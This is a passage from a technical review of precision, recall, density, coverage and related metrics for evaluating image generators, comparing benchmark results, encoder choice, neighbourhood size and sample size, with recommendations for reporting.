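In the re-run, Clipped Density passed 19 checks. It passed everything that Density passed, plus both checks on fidelity when nine of ten modes gradually become rare. Density had passed one of those two in the original run, so the improvement in the total is small. Clipped Density still failed the end-point check with an outlier. Precision Cover was the only fidelity measure to pass it.

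Clipped Coverage passed 14 checks, or 18 if four disputed failures count as passes. Two of the four used identical real and generated distributions in 64 dimensions, and Clipped Coverage scored 0.947 and 0.941, just below the required 0.95. Salvy and colleagues call this threshold too strict.

The other two come from a test with five real modes, in which the generator starts with one mode and gradually adds more until it produces all five real modes and five invented ones. The benchmark requires diversity to stay close to 1 as the invented modes appear. Salvy and colleagues consider this incorrect, because the number of generated samples stays at 1,000 and the real modes receive only half of them at the end. A score that depends on proportions should therefore fall, but the criterion is right for a score based on the support, because the generator still reaches all the real data.

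Räisä and colleagues accept both kinds of score in other tests, so accepting both here would be consistent. The same rule should then apply to other measures. With the benchmark's settings, Recall Cover should fall from 0.97 to about 0.72 as the invented modes appear, so it would probably gain the same two passes as Clipped Coverage. Coverage should fall from 0.97 to 0.87, which is almost exactly the largest drop that the current behaviour check allows.

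With GICDM's correction for hubs, Salvy and colleagues later raised both totals further, again with some revised criteria.

### Altered photographs and Gaussians

Salvy and colleagues also designed tests with real photographs. They split CIFAR-10 into two sets of 25,000 images, treated one as real and the other as generated, and altered them in controlled ways:

- Bad samples: noise images gradually replace generated photographs. Scores should fall in proportion.
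- Lost modes: photographs from one class gradually replace those from the other nine in the generated set. Fidelity should stay level.
- Matched outliers: noise images replace equal shares of both sets. Scores should stay level.

They repeated these tests with 32-dimensional Gaussians. A fourth test, also on Gaussians, shifts the generated set past the real one, with one outlier in each set. The score should fall quickly and by the same amount in both directions.

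Each cell in the next table gives the result for CIFAR-10 first, then the result for Gaussians. For CIFAR-10, a pass means that the paper reports no fault.

| Fidelity measure | Bad samples | Lost modes | Matched outliers | Shift (Gaussians only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved precision | Pass / pass | Pass / pass | Pass / fail | Fail |
| Density | Pass / pass | Pass / pass | Pass / pass | Fail |
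| Precision Cover | Slightly off / fail | Fail / fail | Pass / pass | Pass |
| Integrated α-precision | Slightly off / pass | Pass / fail | Fail / fail | Fail |
| P-precision | Pass / pass | Pass / pass | Fail / fail | Fail |
| TopP | Fail / pass | Pass / fail | Fail / fail | Pass |
| symPrecision | Pass / pass | Fail / fail | Pass / fail | Fail |
| Clipped Density | Pass / pass | Pass / pass | Pass / pass | Pass |

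Density fails only the shift test, because the real outlier has a large ball. Integrated α-precision and P-precision also fail that test, but because they hardly react to small shifts.

Several test results differ between photographs and Gaussians. The encoder may explain why improved precision passes the matched-outlier test on CIFAR-10 but not on Gaussians. Noise images look alike, so their embeddings probably lie close together and have small balls. The Gaussian outliers come from a distribution about ten times as wide as the real one, so they are far apart and have huge balls. If the noise embeddings do lie close together, the CIFAR-10 version tests robustness to an extra cluster more than to isolated outliers.

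The charts for the CIFAR-10 tests show each score relative to its own maximum, so a measure that gives a perfect generator 0.7 can pass these tests, although it would fail many of the benchmark's end-point checks.

Clipped Coverage was the only diversity measure that fell in proportion to the share of bad samples. The paper's only criticism of Coverage and Recall Cover was that they did not, while it also criticized the other measures for instability or vulnerability to outliers. But the proportional fall follows from the paper's definition of diversity. If half of a generator's output is noise and the other half is perfect, ideal recall is still 1, so a score that estimates it accurately would fail this test. Similarly, a score that reflects proportions fails the benchmark's test with invented modes.

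Salvy and colleagues ran two further tests on the clipped scores alone. In one, the real and generated Gaussians had opposite correlations between their components, and both scores fell to 0 as the number of dimensions grew. In the other, the real data were time series of pure noise, and the generated data added a cosine wave to such noise. Both scores began to fall once the wave's amplitude was slightly more than a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, though they fluctuated somewhat with only 5,000 series per set.

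### Average errors in CADMA's tests

*CADMA* measures how far nine diversity scores are from the expected value, instead of deciding whether each one passes. In its "mode collapse" tests, samples move from most of the modes into a single one. The expected score falls in a straight line from 1 to 1/7 for seven Gaussian modes and from 1 to 1/10 for the ten CIFAR-10 classes. In its "outlier pollution" tests, outliers replace the samples taken from the modes. The CIFAR-10 version uses six classes as the real data and photographs from the other four as outliers, and the expected score falls from 1 to 1/3. The table gives the mean absolute errors:

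| Diversity measure | Gaussian, collapse | Gaussian, outliers | CIFAR-10, collapse | CIFAR-10, outliers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity-aware coverage (CADMA) | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| Clipped Coverage | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.035 |
| Recall Cover | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.108 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
| TopR | 0.119 | 0.127 | 0.054 | 0.240 | 0.135 |
| P-recall | 0.255 | 0.283 | 0.080 | 0.079 | 0.174 |
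| symRecall | 0.180 | 0.183 | 0.227 | 0.175 | 0.191 |
| Coverage | 0.204 | 0.203 | 0.239 | 0.189 | 0.209 |
| Improved recall | 0.206 | 0.214 | 0.252 | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| Integrated β-recall | 0.230 | 0.260 | 0.368 | 0.560 | 0.355 |

The gap between the top two is small, and the paper gives no error bars for it. Clipped Coverage has the lower error in one of the four tests. Its second place is still useful evidence because a different team ran the comparison. Clipped Density has no such support here. CADMA's comparison covers only diversity, and all the results above for Clipped Density come from Salvy and colleagues, who proposed it.

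The expected values again assume that diversity should reflect proportions. In the Gaussian collapse test, the six shrinking modes remain in the generator's support until the end, so ideal recall stays at 1 until then. Even an exact calculation of ideal recall would therefore differ from the expected values by about 0.4 on average, a larger error than that of any measure in that column. The table shows how closely each score follows proportions, not how well it estimates ideal recall.

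The errors also depend on a score's starting level, unlike the charts of Salvy and colleagues. This increases the error for integrated β-recall, which may be unable to rise much above 0.5 even for a perfect generator.

Recall Cover and Coverage tie on the 2025 benchmark, but on these controlled tests Recall Cover's average error is less than half of Coverage's. Recall Cover also reacts earlier than Coverage when a mode becomes rare.

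### Cost and overall comparison

Reported running times depend as much on the code as on the measure. On 50,000 real and 50,000 generated face images, Salvy and colleagues used existing code to compute improved precision, improved recall, Density and Coverage together in about 2 minutes. The original code for symPrecision and symRecall took 157 minutes, although these scores require only one more count. A direct implementation of Precision Cover took 88 minutes and one of Recall Cover 68, and a better neighbour search cut this to about 3 minutes. Memory use can also be low. With 50,000 samples per set, the embeddings in *CADMA*'s test filled 970 MB, and its matching method added only 66 MB.

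The Chamfer distances are the fastest to compute of the scores with published times. Vashist and colleagues computed them in about 1 second for 10,000 samples per set, compared with 1.7 seconds for improved precision and recall and 8.4 seconds for FID.

The final table compares all the measures. Its times come from different machines, so small differences mean little.

| Measures | Estimate of the support | Robustness to outliers | Range and score of a perfect generator | Cost |
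|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision-recall curve | None; clusters or a classifier compare the distributions | One outlier barely changes a cluster's share | 0 to 1; reaches (1, 1) in theory, lower with small clusters | Repeated clustering or classifier training |
| Improved precision and recall | Union of balls around real samples for precision, generated samples for recall | Poor; one outlier can inflate a score | 0 to 1; often far below 1 in high dimensions | About 2 minutes for 50,000 samples |
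| Density and Coverage | Balls around real samples | Partial for Density, good for Coverage | Density: 0 to N/k, expected value 1. Coverage: 0 to 1, expected value 0.97 at k = 5 | Same 2 minutes as above |
| Precision Cover and Recall Cover | Balls that must contain several samples from the other set | Good | 0 to 1; about 0.97 at usual settings | About 3 minutes with efficient code |
| Integrated α-precision and β-recall | One ball around a centre for precision; the most central generated samples and real balls for recall | Good for one outlier, unstable for many | 0 to 1; near 1 in theory for α-precision, perhaps only 0.5 for β-recall | Requires training a network, except in the simplified version |
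| P-precision and P-recall | Balls with one shared size limit and graded membership | Good for one outlier, unstable for many | 0 to 1; usually below 1 | Original code ran out of memory at 50,000 samples |
| TopP and TopR | Region where a density estimate exceeds a noise threshold | Good in its own tests, mixed in others | 0 to 1; no fixed expected value | From minutes to over half an hour in different reports |
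| symPrecision and symRecall | Balls around both sets, taking the lower of two scores | Partial | 0 to 1; no higher than improved precision and recall | 157 minutes in the original code, far less if rewritten |
| Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage | Balls around real samples, with capped counts and, for Density, capped radii | Good | 0 to 1; calibrated to 1 | About 4 minutes for Clipped Coverage |
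| CADMA | Balls around real samples, with one-to-one pairing | Good | 0 to 1; near 1 if k is large enough | About 3 minutes |
| Chamfer-Fidelity and Chamfer-Coverage | None; average distance to the nearest sample in the other set | Poor for very distant outliers | 0 upwards, lower is better; depends on the encoder and set size | 4 seconds for 100,000 samples |
| PCE, RCE and RE | None; log distances to nearest neighbours | Partial; logarithms soften large distances | No fixed limits; 0 | A few nearest-neighbour searches |

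## Applying the measures to trained generators: encoder, sample size and neighbourhood size

An evaluator knows what the score should be for artificial data but not for a trained generator, and the score also depends on choices unrelated to the generator. In two papers from 2026, the improved precision of the diffusion model DiT-XL-2 is 0.83 and 0.26. The two evaluations used different encoders, values of k and set sizes.

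### The case against Inception-v3

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, tested whether scores based on Inception-v3 agree with human judgement. They collected images from 41 generators trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, FFHQ faces or bedroom photographs, and paid more than 1,000 people to judge them. Each person saw images from one generator mixed with an equal number of its training images. After 40 practice images, they labelled 200 more as real or generated, and learned after each one whether they were right. An error rate of 0.5 means that people can't tell generated images from real ones.

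Diffusion models had the highest human error rates on three of the four data sets and matched GANs on FFHQ, yet GANs often had better FIDs. Poor variety in the diffusion models did not explain this on ImageNet, where a separate diversity score put most of them closer to the training data than GigaGAN, a GAN with a better FID. People also did not mistake rare real photographs for generated ones, which left the encoder as the remaining explanation.

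With Inception embeddings, none of the common scores correlated strongly with human error rates except on CIFAR-10. Stein and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image most affected the Fréchet distance. With Inception, these parts were often outside the face in face images and were typically a single object in bedroom images. With DINOv2, they included both the main objects and the overall layout, and the Fréchet distance agreed much better with human judgement. Stein and colleagues recommended the second-largest DINOv2 model, which took about 15 minutes to embed 50,000 images on their hardware, compared with 85 minutes for the largest.

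Using a better encoder did not make improved precision reliable. High precision did not consistently go with a high human error rate, even with encoders for which the Fréchet distance worked well. Stein and colleagues therefore preferred the Fréchet distance, although it merges fidelity and diversity. They also left open whether DINOv2 suits medical or scientific images, for which laypeople's judgements are a poor standard.

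### Copies that the scores miss

Stein and colleagues also tested three scores meant to detect copying, including the authenticity score of Alaa and colleagues. To find copies directly, they first divided each generated image's pixel distance to the nearest training image by the average distance from that training image to its own neighbours. A very low ratio suggests a copy.

Most of the CIFAR-10 generators produced exact copies of training images. The team found no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copying on the other three data sets, although a few DiT-XL-2 images (less than 0.5%) closely reconstructed a training image.

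None of the three scores reliably identified the generators that copied most. When the team replaced the training set with test images, which the generators could not have copied, authenticity hardly changed. This fits the earlier calculation showing that authenticity is low even for a perfect generator that copies nothing. The direct search works better, but its threshold needs tuning by hand for each data set and generator.

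### Encoders in recent papers

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use both encoders. Salvy and colleagues followed the 2023 recommendation. Vashist and Li used Inception-v3 in July 2026, and Vashist and colleagues used the largest DINOv2 for their ImageNet benchmark that November. The next table gives improved precision followed by improved recall for three generators that appear in both 2026 papers. IMM can generate an image in one or a few steps, each a single pass through its network.

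| | Inception-v3, k = 3 | DINOv2, k = 3 | DINOv2, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL-2, 250 steps | 0.83 / 0.57 | 0.52 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.35 |
| IMM, one step | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.24 / 0.65 | 0.09 / 0.38 |
| BigGAN | 0.87 / 0.28 | 0.29 / 0.17 | 0.12 / 0.06 |

With Inception-v3, BigGAN has the highest precision of the three models, but with DINOv2 it is far below DiT-XL-2. The DINOv2 ranking fits the human study better, since people found diffusion models more realistic than GANs on ImageNet. The encoder may not be the only cause of the difference, because the set sizes also differ and the BigGAN images in the first column were generated with truncation, while the others may not have been.

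Even with the same encoder, precision depends on how the embeddings are prepared. Vashist and colleagues rescaled each embedding to length 1 for their main results but also published scores without rescaling. At k = 1, rescaling lowered BigGAN's precision from 0.23 to 0.12 but DiT-XL-2's only from 0.27 to 0.26. It also moved BigGAN from slightly above the one-step generator iMF-XL/2 (0.23 against 0.22) to well below it (0.12 against 0.20). BigGAN's embeddings may be shorter than those of real photographs, which would place them nearer the centre and make them hubs, but Vashist and colleagues did not test this.

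An encoder's scores are also unreliable for a generator that was trained against that encoder. The benchmark includes two generators, JiT-H and pMF-H, that were trained further to reduce the Fréchet distance between Inception embeddings. This lowered the FID of JiT-H from 1.65 to 0.39, but its precision with DINOv2 fell from 0.27 to 0.21 and its Chamfer-Fidelity worsened from 56.6 to 61.7. For pMF-H, FID fell from 1.97 to 0.39 and the DINOv2 scores improved as well, so FID alone would not have distinguished the two outcomes.

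### Neighbourhood size

To isolate the effect of k, Vashist and colleagues compared 10,000 images from iMF-XL/2 with 10,000 ImageNet photographs, using Inception-v3 as the encoder. The sixth column below gives the expected Coverage of a perfect generator, calculated with Naeem and colleagues' formula.

| k | Improved precision | Improved recall | Density | Coverage | Coverage of a perfect generator | Chamfer-Fidelity |
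|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 1.06 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10.50 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 1.08 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 11.04 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 11.47 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12.32 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15.12 |

Raising k from 1 to 3 lifts precision from 0.52 to 0.78 and Coverage from 0.50 to 0.88 for the same images. At every k, the generator's Coverage matches the value expected of a perfect generator, so 0.50 at k = 1 is as good a result as 0.97 at k = 5.

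Improved precision and recall have no such formula, but comparing two sets of 10,000 real ImageNet images gave scores of 0.51 and 0.52 at k = 1. By that standard, the one-step model's precision of 0.52 matches that of real photographs, while its recall of 0.44 suggests some lost diversity, which Coverage does not detect.

A large k makes generators hard to tell apart. Precision is 0.98 at k = 20, so even a much better generator could hardly score higher. Density barely depends on k, as expected from its formula. The Chamfer distances change gradually with k, but Chamfer-Fidelity still rises by 5% between k = 1 and k = 3, almost as much as the 6% gap between iMF-XL/2 and DiT-XL-2 in the ImageNet benchmark.

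Comparing generators at the same k is safer, though close rankings can still depend on the choice of k. In the benchmark, BigGAN has slightly higher precision than the one-step generator Drifting-B at k = 1 (0.12 against 0.11) but slightly lower precision at k = 3 (0.29 against 0.30). Salvy and colleagues varied k on faces from a latent diffusion model and found that Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage were relatively stable, probably because both scores correct for neighbourhood size.

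### Set sizes

A larger generated set can make a generator look better, worse or unchanged, depending on the measure. The test in which real ImageNet images stood in for generated ones shows all three effects. With 10,000 reference images, Inception-v3 and k = 1, Vashist and colleagues got these scores:

| "Generated" images | FID | Improved precision | symPrecision | Chamfer-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
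| 10,000 | 4.13 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 10.59 |
| 30,000 | 1.37 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 10.60 |
| 50,000 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 10.61 |

The fall in symPrecision follows from the set sizes alone and does not indicate a loss of fidelity. symPrecision is at most the share of generated balls that contain a real image. At k = 1, a generated ball contains a real image only if its centre's nearest neighbour in the pooled sets is real. If the distributions are identical, this happens with probability N/(N + M − 1), where N is the number of real images and M the number of generated ones. For the three rows, the formula gives 0.50, 0.25 and 0.17, which match the scores in the table.

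The same reasoning shows how a perfect generator's expected score changes when only the generated set grows:

| Change in the score | Measures |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | Improved precision, Density, Chamfer-Fidelity |
| Improves | Coverage, Recall Cover, Chamfer-Coverage |
| Gets worse | symPrecision, Precision Cover |
| Stays near 1, but with more random error | Clipped Coverage |

Improved recall isn't in the table because its balls shrink as the generated set grows, and in the ImageNet test this roughly cancelled the gain from having more balls. CADMA's matching requires sets of equal size, and the entropy-based scores also need them in practice.

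Scores can still depend on sample size when the real and generated sets are equal in size. As both sets grow equally, a perfect generator's Density and expected Coverage stay the same, but both Chamfer distances shrink. A flawed generator may also lose Coverage, because the balls get smaller and errors that were too small to matter before can now leave them empty. An evaluation with 10,000 samples in each set is therefore not comparable with one that has 100,000 in each.

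FID also changes with sample size. The table compares each set of real images with statistics from the full training set of about 1.2 million images, and the difference in FID between using 10,000 and 50,000 images is larger than the gap between many recent generators.

### Can 0.4 mean "40% good samples"?

Salvy and colleagues used Clipped Density to score the images from the human study, with DINOv2, k = 5 and 50,000 images per set. On CIFAR-10, PFGM++ scored highest at 0.39, followed by the diffusion model LSGM-ODE at 0.38, and the highest GAN score was 0.27. On ImageNet, DiT-XL-2 scored 0.74 with mild guidance and 1.00 with strong guidance, and no GAN scored above 0.15.

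The paper interprets a value of 0.4 on CIFAR-10 as equivalent to 40% good samples and 60% bad ones. The human study shows that the generated set can't literally be such a mixture. Suppose 40% of the generated images were indistinguishable from photographs and 60% were obvious failures. Half of the images people saw were real, so someone who rejected just the failures would be wrong only about the good generated images, an error rate of 0.2. But error rates on CIFAR-10 approached 0.5, which they did on no other data set.

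One half of the real CIFAR-10 photographs scores close to 1 against the other half, so the low score is not simply an error in the scale. The embeddings must reflect differences people don't notice, perhaps because the photographs are only 32 pixels wide. Small differences across most of the images could produce a score of 0.4 even if no image is an obvious failure.

DiT-XL-2's score of 1.00 on ImageNet, by contrast, overstates how realistic its images look. Strong guidance made them more convincing to people, but no generator's ImageNet images came close to an error rate of 0.5, at which people would be guessing. People can often recognize DiT-XL-2's images as generated, yet generators on other data sets score only 0.4 with images that people can hardly distinguish from real ones. Clipped Density therefore cannot be used to compare visible realism across data sets.

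Salvy and colleagues suggest that the best score on each data set reflects the number of training images. They count 14 million for ImageNet, but these generators were trained on the 1,000-class version, which has about 1.3 million by Stein and colleagues' count. The pattern still holds with that figure if one excludes the strongly guided model. The best scores are about 0.4 for CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) and FFHQ (70,000), and about 0.74 for ImageNet and the bedrooms (1.5 million by Salvy and colleagues' count). Four data sets that differ in many other ways are too few to establish the cause.

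Within a data set, Clipped Density follows human judgement fairly well, as the correlations in the GICDM comparison showed. Salvy and colleagues report correlations above 0.8 between Clipped Coverage and human error rates on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the bedrooms. The participants judged only realism, so these correlations are further evidence that Clipped Coverage, a diversity score, also depends on fidelity.

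On FFHQ, the correlation was not significant for either score. A VAE had the highest Clipped Density on this dataset, 0.42, even though people found VAE faces the least convincing. VAEs tend to produce smooth, typical-looking images, whose embeddings may lie close to those of many real images even when the images don't look real.

### One step against 250

The November 2026 benchmark covers about 30 ImageNet generators, with 100,000 generated and 100,000 real images for each. Vashist and colleagues used DINOv2 embeddings normalized to length 1, with k = 1, for every score below except FID. They multiplied the Chamfer distances by 100. Lower is better for FID and both Chamfer scores.

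| | Steps | FID | Improved precision | Improved recall | Chamfer-Fidelity | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMM | 1 | 8.11 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 80.50 | 59.99 |
| IMM | 2 | 3.67 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 72.10 | 56.95 |
| IMM | 8 | 1.69 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 63.62 | 54.89 |
| DiT-XL-2 | 250 | 1.92 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 58.00 | 53.91 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 1 | 2.09 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 76.17 | 62.56 |
| pMF-H | 1 | 1.97 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 59.89 | 53.76 |

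One-step IMM is more diverse than DiT-XL-2 by improved recall (0.38 against 0.35) but less diverse by Chamfer-Coverage (59.99 against 53.91, where lower is better). Vashist and colleagues think recall is the measure at fault, partly because it stops improving after two sampling steps, whereas the Chamfer scores improve with every increase in steps.

This result may well come from a flaw in the recall measure. One-step IMM images lie far from real photographs, and if they also lie far from each other, the balls around them are large and cover many real images. But the result is not specific to one encoder or one k, since IMM also has the higher recall in the other two columns of the earlier table.

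Chamfer-Coverage has its own bias, because poor image quality raises it even when diversity is unchanged. In the test with damaged photographs, it rose from 31.40 to 35.03 as the noise increased, although every original still had its own copy. One-step IMM could therefore produce poor but varied images, which would explain both results. Participants in the human study did not rate diversity, so the study can't show which model is more varied.

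Recall and Chamfer-Coverage rank generators the same way when the difference in diversity is large. Random samples from one-step IMM look more varied than BigGAN's, and IMM scores much better on both recall (0.38 versus 0.06) and Chamfer-Coverage (59.99 versus 70.67, where lower is better). BigGAN has the better FID, at 6.67 versus 8.11 for IMM.

Vashist and colleagues also conclude that generators with few steps still trail DiT-XL-2, but their results include exceptions. The one-step pMF-H has a slightly better Chamfer-Coverage than DiT-XL-2. A version of pMF-H trained further on a Fréchet distance that isn't limited to Inception beats DiT-XL-2 on both Chamfer scores, with 52.02 and 51.83, the best values in the benchmark. That training optimizes distances between embeddings, so the lead may overstate how much better the images look.

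### What to report

Other researchers can compare a score with their own only if the report states:

- **The encoder**, including its size, weights and layer, and whether the evaluator rescaled the embeddings. Image preparation belongs here too. Stein and colleagues found that a different method of shrinking the FFHQ photographs raised one GAN's FID by 1.0.
- **The value of k** and the exact measure, since "precision" can refer to several formulas.
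- **The number of real and generated samples.** Equal sets avoid many of the problems above.
- **The reference set**, including whether it comes from the training data and how it balances the classes. Training images reward copying, so a second score against held-out images is useful. The score of other real images under the same settings gives readers a point of comparison.
- **The generator's settings**, such as truncation, guidance and the number of steps.
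- **Repeated runs**, with their spread and what changed between them. In the ImageNet benchmark, Vashist and colleagues drew three sets of images from each generator, and the standard deviation of precision and recall was below 0.005. Retraining can add more variation. When Vashist and Li repeated their experiments on a small collection of flower photographs with three random seeds, the standard deviation reached 0.03 for precision and 0.02 for recall.
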